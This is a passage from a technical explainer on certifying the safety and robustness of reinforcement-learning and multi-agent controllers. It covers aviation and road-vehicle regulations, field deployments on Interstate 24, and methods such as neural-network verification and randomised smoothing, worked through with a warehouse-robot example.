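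EASA is working on the gap. In June 2026 it released Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper (EASA, 2026), which adds reinforcement learning and "Level 3" systems (those that may operate with no human present). Consultation closed on 12 August. Binding rules are further off. In November 2025 EASA published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07, which it presents as its response to the AI Act's high-risk requirements. The proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves reinforcement learning for later, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. In September 2026 AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had not yet answered the comments it received, and that a second proposal would apply the framework to particular areas of aviation.

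EASA's general position has stayed the same throughout. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) argues that assurance effort should match the safety risk and the degree of reliance on the AI system. The paper lists robustness testing as part of the assurance evidence and does not mention formal proof.

Industry standards are at a similar stage. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aircraft, is drafting a document called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. Regulators could accept compliance with it as evidence of safety, as they do with the existing standard for aircraft software. According to the committee's slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue covers only supervised models that do not adapt in service, and only up to level C, while reinforcement learning is left to the second issue.

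The committee then hoped to publish the standard in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists a target of 31 December 2026. It also lists a target of 30 June 2027 for a separate report on the standard's gaps for reinforcement learning, but that report won't by itself give developers a method of compliance.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has proceeded case by case. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe an agreement between the FAA and Collins Aerospace on how a small neural network could meet existing rules. The network recommends cruising altitudes to a pilot, a function the parties chose because it is at level D, where a failure would have only minor effects. Collins documented the design and its operating limits, the training data and process, and the test results. Nothing in that account suggests that the FAA asked for a robustness proof.

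The FAA expects applicants to set requirements for "sensitivity", meaning how much a network's output changes when its input changes. A certified radius would be relevant evidence, but so would measurements on a well-chosen sample of inputs. The agency also worries that ED-324 focuses too much on how developers build a model and too little on evaluating the finished one. A certificate is the kind of evidence the FAA wants more of, because it describes the finished policy regardless of how it was built.

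### Standards for neural networks and road vehicles

A developer who chooses proof can follow an international standard, the ISO/IEC 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 (2021), a technical report, surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods. Part 2 (2023) explains how to select, apply and manage formal methods.

Part 2 defines several properties that a developer might prove, including stability and reachability. Stability is the extent to which a network's output stays the same when its inputs change. Reachability is whether an AI agent can reach a given set of states in a given environment. At the warehouse crossing, stability corresponds to the guarantee that the action doesn't change, and reachability to the guarantee that no collision occurs during the run. The standard sets no minimum radius for robots or cars, and nobody has to use it unless a law, a customer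 or an insurer requires it.

For road vehicles, ISO 21448 (2022), *Safety of the Intended Functionality*, covers hazards that arise even when nothing has broken, such as a camera mistaking a reflection for an obstacle. Developers look for the conditions that trigger such hazards and reduce the risk in known scenarios. They then have to argue that dangerous scenarios they haven't thought of are rare enough. They can use analysis, simulation, and tests on tracks and public roads. A developer might, for example, set a target number of kilometres to drive without a certain event, and that distance would then determine how low an event rate a clean test record could support.

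The standard leaves cybersecurity threats to other documents. An attacker who chooses the worst possible sensor error is therefore outside its scope, although the same error may be within scope if it happens by accident. A certificate covers any error within the perturbation set, whatever its cause.

UL 4600, first published in 2020, requires a safety case but does not prescribe a design or a fixed set of tests. A safety case is a structured argument that a product is acceptably safe, with evidence for each step and an independent assessment of the whole. A mathematical proof can support one step of the argument, but the developer still has to defend the proof's assumptions, such as that sensor errors stay within the stated radius. Bezzecchi and colleagues list UL 4600 among the documents that the drafters of ED-324 considered.

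### One hundred cars on Interstate 24

In November 2022 the CIRCLES consortium, a group of universities and industry and public partners, sent 100 specially equipped cars into rush-hour traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee, to smooth out stop-and-go waves. These waves form in dense traffic when one driver brakes and each driver behind brakes a little harder, until cars farther back stop. The experiment is probably the best-known field test of learned controllers in a large group of vehicles, and people sometimes cite it as an example of MARL.

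In *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024) describe training the policy for one car, rather than jointly for several, in a simulator that replayed driving data recorded on the same highway. They then ran copies of it in many cars, which did not negotiate with one another. The test therefore provides evidence about many copies of one policy in the same traffic, but little evidence about teams whose members have learned to rely on each other.

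They were not fully independent either. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a control system with two layers. A central planner used live traffic data to compute target speeds and sent them to the cars over the mobile network. A controller in each car then determined how that car drove. The system could accommodate both conventional and learned controllers, and the fleet included several makes of car with different control inputs.

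Safety rested mainly on components outside the neural network. Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing*, explain that the policy chose a speed setting for each car's factory-fitted adaptive cruise control, which still maintained a distance from the car in front. The design also limited the gap so that the car could neither follow too closely nor fall far behind. Every car had a human driver who could take over.

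With this arrangement, an absurdly high speed setting need not cause a collision, because the cruise control still slows down behind a slower car. An absurdly low setting is harder to deal with because the cruise control would obey it, and the car could obstruct faster traffic behind it. False traffic data might also have affected many cars at once through the central planner. A certificate for one car's policy would not cover that case unless its perturbation set included errors in the planner's targets.

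None of the three accounts reports a robustness certificate for the learned policy. The researchers relied instead on simulation, supervised driving before the main test, and the safety layer. Lichtlé and colleagues report a trend of 15% to 20% lower energy use around the controlled cars, estimated from roadside camera footage and a fuel consumption model, but they note that exact measurement is difficult.

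The test is short for a safety record. Even if every car had driven 200 miles a day for five days, the fleet would have covered 100,000 miles, a small fraction of what Kalra and Paddock's method requires to support a claim about injuries.

### Other systems in use and in simulation

A later deployment on the same highway does use MARL. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls it the first of its kind. Its 67 learned controllers adjust the speed limits on electronic signs along 17 miles of Interstate 24 as traffic changes. The researchers trained the policy in a traffic simulator and installed it without retraining it on the road. By April 2024 the system had made about ten million decisions, which affected some eight million trips.

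Action masking removes forbidden speed limits before the policy chooses what the signs display, and safety guards then check the choice against the rules of the traffic centre and the Tennessee Department of Transportation. These mechanisms can enforce a rule, such as a maximum difference between neighbouring signs, whatever the neural network outputs.

The policy ran without intervention from the guards up to 98% of the time. If that share applied to all ten million decisions, the guards changed at least 200,000 of them. The guards were therefore a working part of the controller, and an evaluation of the neural network alone would not have described the deployed system.

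The guards can ensure that each displayed limit is permissible, but not that it suits the traffic. A faulty road sensor could still lead the policy to choose 70 miles per hour just upstream of a queue, if 70 is allowed there. Zhang and colleagues measured how the policy coped with differences between the simulator and the real road, but they report no certified radius or proved minimum reward.

In 2024 the operators would have struggled to obtain either for a system of this size. CPS-VO's *Certified Robust Learning for Multi-Agent Planning and Control* describes a project that the US National Science Foundation is funding until May 2027. Its abstract calls theoretical guarantees for multi-agent policies an open problem and a crucial challenge for safe deployment. Both Interstate 24 projects went ahead anyway, with conventional components and human drivers between the learned policy and the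 physical danger.

Warehouse robot fleets are larger, but less public information is available about their safety. In July 2025 Amazon announced DeepFleet, an AI model to coordinate the movement of robots across its warehouses, and said it would make the fleet's travel 10% more efficient. Amazon trained the model on records of how its robots had moved, so it is not a clear case of reinforcement learning, although the task closely resembles the warehouse crossing. The announcement doesn't mention a robustness certificate, but this is weak evidence either way because companies seldom publish their internal safety analyses.

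Air traffic control has a more openly documented system, but so far it has run only in simulation. Project Bluebird is a partnership between the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, which controls en-route flights over the UK. Its researchers built a digital twin, a detailed computer model, of London's area control centre from data on more than 20 million flights, then trained a reinforcement-learning agent to manage aircraft in it. Assurance Platform's *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* presents an assurance case for this agent, with explainability as its stated goal. An explanation of the agent's actions may help a controller catch a mistake, but it does not bound how the agent will act when a radar position is wrong.

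## How can a solver prove that a policy never picks a bad action?

For a single decision, software can bound how a policy will act when a reading is wrong. Suppose the southern robot at the warehouse crossing measures 4.0 metres to the crossing and 6.0 metres to the western robot. Each reading may be off by up to 0.5 metres, and the robot ought to wait. Marzari and colleagues describe such a problem by three items: the network $f$, the region $X$ of possible inputs, and the set $Y$ of forbidden outputs. Here $X$ is a square of readings, and $Y$ contains every output that scores "go" at least as high as "wait". The policy violates the property exactly when

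$$\exists\, x \in X : f(x) \in Y$$

A solver looks for such an $x$. If it finds one, engineers have a reading on which the robot picks a bad action. If it proves that none exists, they have a step-wise guarantee.

The choice of $Y$ determines what a proof guarantees. If $Y$ contains every action except the one the policy normally takes, the proof guarantees that the action stays the same. If $Y$ contains only the actions that a safety rule forbids, the proof guarantees that the policy avoids those actions, but the policy may still switch between permitted ones.

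### Exact search

Most networks in this work are built from ReLUs, units that compute $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. A ReLU is active when it passes on its input instead of outputting zero. If we fix which ReLUs are active, the network is a linear function, and a standard algorithm can quickly check it for bad inputs. But a network with 300 ReLUs has up to $2^{300}$ combinations of active and inactive units, or about $10^{90}$, which is too many to check one by one.

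Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers combine this kind of case analysis with arithmetic. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) is an SMT solver designed for ReLU networks. It represents each ReLU by two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and temporarily allows their values to violate the ReLU function while it searches for a solution. It then repairs these violations one by one. It splits the problem into an active and an inactive case only after repairing the same ReLU five times. Each split narrows the possible values elsewhere in the network, and the solver often needed to split only about 10% of the ReLUs.

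Mixed-integer programming gives the same cases to a general-purpose optimiser. If a ReLU's input $z$ lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, its output $y$ satisfies

$$y \ge 0, \quad y \ge z, \quad y \le u a, \quad y \le z - l(1-a), \quad a \in \{0, 1\}$$

Setting $a = 1$ forces $y = z$, and setting $a = 0$ forces $y = 0$. The optimiser then searches for the reading at which "go" scores highest relative to "wait". If "go" still scores lower than "wait" there, the robot always waits.

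Katz and colleagues compared the two approaches on eight simple queries about two networks, with a four-hour limit. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, solved three queries in about a second each but timed out on those that needed case splits. Of four general SMT solvers, two solved two queries each and two solved none. Reluplex solved all eight, each within 93 seconds. Every query had a solution, so the comparison tested whether the solvers could find violations, not whether they could prove that none exist.

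### What the solver proved about ACAS Xu

The two networks belong to ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that is the field's standard example. Its inputs are the distance, angle and heading of an intruder and the speeds of both aircraft. Its outputs are scores for five advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The scores originally came from a lookup table of over 2 gigabytes. Engineers explored replacing it with 45 neural networks, each with 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers, because together they fit into less than 3 megabytes. Each network maps a situation to an action, as a policy does, although it was not trained by trial and error.

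Developers had already run the system through 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues set out to prove ten properties, including these:

| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| The score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold when the intruder is distant and much slower | Proved for 41 networks, timed out on 4 |
| "Clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory in similar conditions | Proved for 1 network, violated by 35 |
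| The advisory is never "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead (two properties) | Proved for all 42 networks tested |
| The advisory is "strong right" when a nearby intruder approaches from the left | Proved for the 1 network tested |
| The advisory is never a strong turn when vertical separation is large | Timed out on the 1 network tested |
| After "weak left", with large vertical separation, the advisory is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | Violated by the 1 network tested |

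The 35 violations were acceptable because the networks are meant to favour repeating their previous advisory. The violation in the last row confirmed a fault that had appeared in simulation, and the researchers planned to retrain the network.

The proofs in the first row took about four and a half days in total. Proof time rose steeply with the size of the input region. For one input point, Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove that errors of up to 0.01 could not change the advisory, and four hours to prove this for errors of up to 0.1.

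These results cover only the network's advisories. A proof that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" when an intruder is ahead does not establish that the aircraft turns early enough to avoid a collision. Katz and colleagues left that question to future work because it also requires a model of how aircraft move.

### Bounds that avoid most of the search

Many proofs don't need an exact search. To prove that the robot waits, a solver only needs to show that the "wait" score stays above the "go" score. Suppose a tiny network takes a scaled reading $x$ between 0.4 and 0.6. It computes $h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x)$ as the "wait" score and $h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x - 0.1)$ as the "go" score. The robot waits as long as the margin $h_1 - h_2$ is positive.

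Interval bound propagation carries a range of values through the network, one operation at a time. It gives $h_1$ the range [0.4, 0.6] and $h_2$ the range [0.3, 0.5], so the computed margin ranges from 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 to 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. The proof fails because this range includes negative values, even though the actual margin is always $x - (x - 0.1) = 0.1$. The lower bound of −0.1 combines $h_1$ at $x = 0.4$ with $h_2$ at $x = 0.6$, but $x$ cannot have both values at once.

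Linear relaxation avoids this by bounding each unit with a linear function of the input. Both ReLUs are active over the whole range, so $h_1 = x$ and $h_2 = x - 0.1$ exactly. Subtracting them cancels $x$ and gives 0.1.

A ReLU that may be active or inactive needs an approximation. For an input $z$ between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$,

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \text{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u(z - l)}{u - l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

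Move the reading to the range [0.05, 0.25]. The input to $h_2$ now runs from −0.05 to 0.15, and the upper line becomes $h_2 \le 0.75(x - 0.05)$. Therefore

$$h_1 - h_2 \;\ge\; x - 0.75(x - 0.05) \;=\; 0.25x + 0.0375 \;\ge\; 0.05$$

which proves that the robot waits. Intervals would give a lower bound of −0.1. The linear bound happens to equal the true minimum here, but in deep networks the approximations usually add up and leave a gap.

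The slope $\alpha$ of the lower line can be chosen freely, and the choice can determine whether a proof succeeds. If a second rule limited the margin to 0.2, $\alpha = 0$ would give an upper bound of 0.25, which is too high to prove the rule, while $\alpha = 1$ would give 0.1, which is low enough. The verifier α,β-CROWN tunes these slopes automatically, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

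When the bounds are still too loose, a verifier can split the problem into parts and bound each one separately. Here it can split the original range [0.4, 0.6] into four equal parts. On the first part, [0.4, 0.45], intervals give $h_1$ the range [0.4, 0.45] and $h_2$ the range [0.3, 0.35], so the margin lies in [0.05, 0.15]. The other three parts give the same result, which completes the proof. Two halves would not have been enough, because the lower bound on the margin would be exactly zero in each.

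Branch and bound applies this idea selectively, dropping each part as soon as the bounds settle it and dividing only what remains. Dividing the inputs works well when there are few. Splitting each input into four parts gives 1,024 boxes for the five inputs of ACAS Xu, but about $10^{38}$ for a laser scanner with 64 beams. For networks with many inputs, verifiers usually split ReLUs into active and inactive cases instead. α,β-CROWN builds these case conditions into its linear bounds, which a graphics processor can compute quickly, and uses mixed-integer programming only for smaller networks.

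### Acting and training on worst-case bounds

A controller can also use such bounds while it operates. CARRL (Certified Adversarially-Robust Reinforcement Learning), an early method proposed by Lütjens and colleagues in 2020, does this for policies that learn action values. According to *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, CARRL computes a lower bound on each action's value over all states within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the observed one, then picks the action with the highest bound.

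Suppose the southern robot's network gives "go" a value of 0.9 and "wait" a value of 0.6 at the measured distances. An ordinary policy would go. But if a crash is likely at some distance within the error range, the lower bound might be −4 for "go" and 0.5 for "wait", so CARRL would wait.

The bound applies to the network's estimate of future reward, which may be wrong. If the network never learned that a certain approach ends in a collision, its estimate for "go" will be too high, and so will the lower bound. CARRL can also make a robot too cautious. With a large enough $\varepsilon$, "go" always has a bad worst case, and the robot never crosses.

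CARRL leaves the trained network as it is. Zhang and colleagues changed the training, also in 2020. They modelled the problem as a state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP), in which an adversary alters what the agent observes but not the true state. Their training method adds a penalty to the usual loss $L$:

$$L(\pi) + \kappa \max_{\lVert s' - s \rVert \le \varepsilon} D\big(\pi(s), \pi(s')\big)$$

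Here $D$ measures how far the policy's output moves when the observation changes from $s$ to $s'$, and $\kappa$ sets the weight of the penalty. The maximum is hard to compute exactly. A relaxation like the linear bounds above overestimates it, while a gradient-based search for a bad $s'$ can underestimate it. Training against the overestimate should also make the network easier to verify, because it favours networks whose bounds are tight.

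SA-MDP training does not produce a certificate, so engineers still have to run a verifier on the finished policy. Its penalty makes large changes in output less likely around the states that occur in training, but doesn't rule them out there or elsewhere.

### How well current verifiers perform

VNN-COMP, an annual competition, has compared verifiers on shared problems since 2020. Its ACAS Xu benchmark contains 186 pairs of a network and a property, each with a 116-second time limit. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

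In 2026, α,β-CROWN came first among 13 tools with 2,344 out of 2,400 points on the main track. It resolved 3,164 of 3,373 problems, with proofs for 1,982 and counterexamples for 1,182. These totals include many image classifiers, so they are weak evidence about controllers. The control benchmarks are small by comparison. Ladner and colleagues list their sizes, and *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes several of the tasks.

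| Benchmark | What it checks | Parameters | Inputs | Problems in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Collision-avoidance advisories | 13,000 | 5 | 186 |
| LinearizeNN | Whether an aircraft taxiing controller stays close to a simple linear model | 203,000 | 4 | 60 |
| LSNC-ReLU | Stability of a simulated quadrotor | 275 | 6 | 80 |
| cersyve | Learned safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | 12 |

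A second track included a cruise-control benchmark and two new variants of ACAS Xu. α,β-CROWN scored the full 600 points on the track's six benchmarks, so no other tool beat it on any of them. The scoring is relative, so a tool can get full marks without solving every problem.

The four benchmarks in the table have at most six inputs each. A warehouse robot with a laser scanner has many more, so success on these benchmarks is weak evidence that its policy could be verified in a reasonable time.

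Marzari and colleagues compared verifiers on policies trained for simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole or landing a simulated spacecraft. Many tools took similar times on ACAS Xu, but their times differed on these policies. Methods based on bounds outperformed exact solvers as the number of problems grew, and α,β-CROWN and ModelVerification.jl scaled well. All the policies were fully connected ReLU networks that choose from a short list of actions, so the comparison doesn't cover policies with memory or continuous actions.

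A verifier based on a sound method can still issue a false certificate if its code has a bug. The 2026 competition recorded incorrect results or missing counterexamples for eight of the tools. α,β-CROWN had one, NeuralSAT had 94, and Agate had 955, which its developer blamed on a late bug. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none recorded, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

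A subtler problem is that verifiers usually reason about exact numbers, whereas computers round. Kaulen and colleagues found inputs that violated a property on one machine but not on another. Reluplex itself used rounded arithmetic, so it could not guarantee soundness. A certificate with almost no margin may therefore fail on the robot's own processor, which is one reason EASA is concerned about converting a trained network into onboard software. The competition's organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

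### Mapping every bad input

A single counterexample doesn't reveal how common failures are. Preimage enumeration looks for every counterexample, meaning every input in $X$ that leads to an output in $Y$. Engineers can use the resulting set to collect more training data where the policy fails, or to judge how large the problem is. Computing the set exactly is even harder than checking whether any such input exists, so most recent tools approximate it.

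Marzari and colleagues report the following results from their earlier work. VCAS is a collision-avoidance system that gives vertical advisories, and Dubin's rejoin is a task in which an aircraft joins a formation.

| Task | Method | Unsafe region found | Error | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | Exact | 100% | 0% | 6,352 |
| VCAS | PREMAP | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 |
| VCAS | RF-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 |
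| Dubin's rejoin | PREMAP | 78.7% | 0% | 656 |
| Dubin's rejoin | RF-ProVe | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 |

PREMAP was about 500 times faster than exact enumeration on VCAS, but its map left out 9.2% of the unsafe region. That may be acceptable for debugging. Treating everything outside the map as safe would be dangerous, because a robot programmed to avoid only the mapped inputs could still fail on the unsafe ones the map missed. To decide which inputs a robot should avoid, engineers need a map guaranteed to contain every unsafe input, even if it also includes some safe ones.

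RF-ProVe relies on sampling and gives only probabilistic guarantees. It was even faster, and on the harder task it found more of the region. Its developers also ran the comparison, so some caution is warranted.

### Checking each agent of a team

A verifier can check each agent's network in a team against its own input region and forbidden outputs. Marzari and colleagues define a violation by a cooperative team as a violation by at least one agent, so the checks can run in parallel. If every agent passes and all readings stay within their regions, no agent picks a forbidden action at that step. If each check certifies that an agent's action is unchanged, the joint action is unchanged too.

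In principle, CARRL's rule would also work for a team trained with VDN. VDN's team value is the sum of the agents' values, so the agents' lower bounds add up to a lower bound for the team. If each agent picks the action with its own highest lower bound, the team gets the highest guaranteed sum, though that sum is still a learned estimate.

Policies with memory are harder to check because a proof for one history doesn't cover the others. A full proof has to cover every memory state that a real history could produce. No current tool can identify exactly those states, so verifiers check a larger set and may report violations that could never happen.

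Separate checks can prevent a collision under some rules but not others. Suppose the southern robot must never go while the western robot is within 6 metres of the crossing. This rule restricts only the southern robot, so a verifier needs to check only that robot's network. If sensor errors are at most 0.5 metres, it checks every reading of the western robot's distance up to 6.5 metres. If the check succeeds, the two robots never both go while the western robot is within 6 metres, whatever the western robot's network does. The guarantee fails if a shelf hides the western robot.

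Now suppose that whichever robot is closer goes first. The rule is then that they must not both go. Neither robot can break this rule alone, and forbidding each one to go would be pointless because each has to go sometimes. A verifier therefore has to examine both networks in one query and link their inputs, because both robots are measuring the same two positions. Without that link, it would consider impossible cases in which each robot is several metres closer than the other, much as the interval method let $x$ be 0.4 and 0.6 at once. The linked query could find the real danger, which is a near tie where small sensor errors make each robot measure itself as the closer one.

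The standard file format for verification problems has only recently supported such joint queries. Ladner and colleagues report that version 2.0, which the competition adopted in 2026, allows a single property to refer to several networks. Joint queries are also larger. In 2017, Katz and colleagues tried something similar by placing two copies of one network side by side to compare their outputs over all inputs. The query had twice as many ReLUs and was not limited to a small region, so they succeeded only on small networks.

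## How does random noise produce certificates for an agent and for a team?

The solvers described so far analyse the individual units of a network, so they can fail on large networks. Randomised smoothing only needs to run the network. It adds random noise to an observation many times, counts how often the policy picks each action, and derives a certified radius from the counts. It works with networks of any size or design, which makes it attractive for teams, but its certificates hold only with a stated confidence.

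### A vote over noisy readings

In units of 10 metres, the southern robot's two distances of 4.0 and 6.0 metres become 0.4 and 0.6. Smoothing adds a random error to each, drawn from a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with standard deviation $\sigma = 0.1$, or one metre. If the policy picks "wait" on 80% of these noisy copies and "go" on 20%, the smoothed policy waits, because it takes the most frequent action.

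Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter worked out in 2019, for classifiers, how large an error this vote can withstand. As Mu and colleagues restate the theorem, the winner stays the same for every error with an $\ell_2$ size of up to

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here $p_A$ is a lower bound on the winner's share of the vote and $p_B$ an upper bound on the runner-up's share. $\Phi(x)$ is the fraction of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.8) \approx 0.84$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.2) \approx -0.84$,

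$$R \approx \frac{0.1}{2}(0.84 + 0.84) = 0.084$$

which is 84 centimetres. The robot still waits if one reading is wrong by that much, or if both are wrong by 59 centimetres.

A sensor error shifts the whole cloud of noisy readings. Because the cloud is wide, it still mostly overlaps its old position after a small shift, so the vote can't change much. In the worst case, all the "go" readings lie beyond a straight line and the error pushes the cloud directly towards it. An error of size $r$ then leaves "wait" with a $\Phi(0.84 - r/\sigma)$ share of the vote, which is 63% at $r = 0.05$ and 50% at $r = 0.084$.

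In the formula, wider noise seems to strengthen the certificate, but it also blurs the differences that the policy relies on. If the noise had a standard deviation of four metres, a reading of 4.0 metres would mean very little and the vote would probably split.

The exact shares are unknown, so engineers estimate them from samples and use a confidence bound. This limits the radius even when every sample agrees. After 10,000 unanimous votes, the lower bound on $p_A$ at 99% confidence is $0.01^{1/10{,}000} \approx 0.9995$, which gives a radius of about $3.3\sigma$. A robot that takes 10,000 samples for each decision and decides ten times per second has to run its network 100,000 times per second. The theorem concerns the exact shares, so a new round of sampling can still produce a different winner by chance near the edge of the radius, where the true winner's share may be barely more than half.

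### From actions to rewards

Wu and colleagues adapted smoothing to policies that learn action values. Their method, CROP, averages each action's value over the noisy copies and picks the action with the highest average. It then uses the lowest and highest possible values to rescale the averages to between 0 and 1, and substitutes them for $p_A$ and $p_B$ in the formula.

Suppose values range from −10 for a crash to 2 for both robots getting across, and the averages are 1.5 for "wait" and −1 for "go". Rescaled to between 0 and 1, the averages become 0.96 and 0.75, which gives a radius of about 0.053. If the range were −50 to 10, the same averages would give a radius below 0.01. The range of a network's outputs isn't known in advance, so CROP estimates it from a large set of states and clips any value outside it.

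Wu and colleagues applied CROP to nine training methods in four environments, including the Atari games Freeway and Pong. RadialRL, which trains against worst-case errors, had the largest radii on Freeway, while a version of the SA-MDP training described earlier did best on Pong. Freeway tolerated far more noise, with $\sigma$ up to 1.0, while most methods on Pong needed a value between 0.01 and 0.03. The radius on Pong rose and fell periodically during play, so an average radius can hide the moments when a policy is easiest to mislead.

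CROP also certifies the total reward, and two of its three reward bounds treat a whole run as one long noisy input. If the error at each of $H$ steps is at most $\varepsilon$, the combined error over the run has a size of at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{H}$. The $p$-th percentile of the reward under attack is then at least as high as the $p'$-th percentile of the reward in noisy runs without an attack, where

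$$p' = \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{H}}{\sigma}\right)$$

Suppose a run at the crossing lasts 20 steps, the western robot is treated as part of the environment, $\sigma = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$ (10 centimetres). For the median, $p = 0.5$ and $p' \approx 0.33$. If 95% of the noisy runs score 2 and the rest end in a crash, the certified median is still 2, but almost half of the attacked runs could end in a crash. The certificate weakens as runs get longer. For a run of 1,000 steps, $p'$ drops below 0.001, so the certified median would be −10.

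The bound on the average reward is weaker. It subtracts

$$\frac{J_{\max} - J_{\min}}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\varepsilon\sqrt{H}$$

from the average over noisy runs, where $J_{\min}$ and $J_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest possible totals. In the 20-step example this comes to about 4.3 points, which turns an average of 1.4 into a guarantee of −2.9. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this bound is usually loose.

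CROP finds its third bound, on the absolute minimum, by search. For each state, it calculates how large an error must be to make the agent choose the second-best action, the third-best, and so on. It then follows every action that an error of size $\varepsilon$ could cause and reports the lowest total at the end of any branch. There are eight runs to check if the southern robot's choice can be manipulated at three steps of every possible run, and about a million if it can be manipulated at all 20.

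This search assumes a deterministic environment, in which each action leads to exactly one next state. On Freeway, the certified minimum matched the result of actual attacks across a wide range of error sizes. On Pong, CROP could certify a reward above zero only with little noise and small errors.

### An attacker who adapts

CROP's proofs for whole runs treat the errors as a fixed sequence, but a real attacker can watch the robot and react. Suppose the noise at the first step happens to make the southern robot edge forward, and the attacker falsifies the second reading only in runs where this happens. The smoothing theorem assumes that all the noisy readings shift together, but here only some of them shift.

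Certificates for single actions don't have this problem, because they cover every error within the radius, however the attacker chooses it. But a single uncertified step is enough to break a reward guarantee that depends on every action staying the same. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, certify the total reward directly and let individual actions change. Their attacker has a budget $B$ for the whole run,

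$$\sqrt{\sum_t \lVert \epsilon_t \rVert_2^2} \le B$$

where $\epsilon_t$ is the error at step $t$. The attacker may spread this budget over many steps or spend all of it on the one that matters most.

The usual proof for smoothing relies on the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a result about statistical tests that identifies the policy most vulnerable to a given shift. Kumar and colleagues had to prove a version that also covers attackers who adapt. They show that an attacker who acts at random gains nothing over one who follows a fixed rule, because some outcome of the random choices must be at least as harmful as the average. They then work backwards from the end of the run, combining the error at each step with the error at the step before it. This leaves the worst-case probability unchanged, because Gaussian noise is the same in every direction, so only the size of the shift matters. By the end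 of the argument, the attacker's whole budget is applied to the first reading, before the attacker has seen anything to adapt to.

The result is short. If a run succeeds with probability at least $p$ under the noise alone, it succeeds under attack with probability at least

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{B}{\sigma}\right)$$

Suppose 95% of noisy runs at the crossing succeed. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and $B = 0.1$, at least 74% still succeed under attack. If successful runs score 2 and all others score −10, the average is 1.4 without an attack and is guaranteed to be at least about −1.1 under attack. Setting $B = \varepsilon\sqrt{H}$ reproduces CROP's percentile formula, so CROP's bound also holds against adaptive attackers.

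The robot needs only one random draw per reading at run time, not 10,000, because engineers do the extensive sampling beforehand over many noisy runs.

Kumar and colleagues tested the method on Freeway, a shortened Pong and two simple control tasks, Cartpole and Mountain Car, with 10,000 runs for each certificate. On Pong and Cartpole, the smoothed policy's guaranteed average was higher than an ordinary policy's actual average under attack. The smoothed policies also performed much better under attack than their certificates guaranteed, although this may only mean that the attack was weak. Kumar and colleagues also constructed a game that meets the bound exactly, which shows that the bound can't be improved without further assumptions. Unlike most tasks, that game depends entirely on one number in one reading.

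Kumar and colleagues leave multi-agent applications to future work, but the theorem could also cover a team if engineers treated both robots as one system and joined their readings into one long observation. With $N$ agents and an error of up to $\varepsilon$ per agent at each of $H$ steps, the budget has to be $\varepsilon\sqrt{NH}$. For two robots over 20 steps and errors of 10 centimetres, a success rate of 95% under noise gives a guarantee of 84%. For ten robots over 200 steps, the same error and success rate give a guarantee of less than 1%. Kumar and colleagues found the same limit in a full game of Pong, where the certificates don't scale with the game's length.

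### One radius per agent

Mu and colleagues developed a form of smoothing for cooperative teams. They start from the obvious extension, voting on the team's joint action. Suppose four robots each independently wait on 90% of noisy samples, with $\sigma = 0.1$. All four wait together on only 66% of samples, and the next most common joint action occurs on 7%. The formula gives a radius of 0.093 for the four robots' combined errors.

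Taking a separate vote for each robot gives each one a radius of 0.128, and all four can have errors of that size at once. This works because each robot acts only on its own observation. The separate radii also show which agent is the most fragile. The team's radius is the smallest of them, so if a southern robot has a radius of 0.12 and a western robot has 0.03, their joint action is safe from errors of up to 0.03 in each robot's readings.

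With separate votes, the chance of at least one error grows with the number of votes. Each radius is estimated from random samples and may be too large with probability up to $\alpha$. Ten agents over 200 steps need 2,000 radii, so with $\alpha = 0.01$, up to 20 of them could be too large on average, and a single one can make the minimum too large.

To deal with this, Mu and colleagues test whether each agent's most frequent action really has more than half of the vote. The test produces a p-value, the probability of a result at least this lopsided if the true share were only half. They multiply the p-value by an importance factor, which for agent $n$ is

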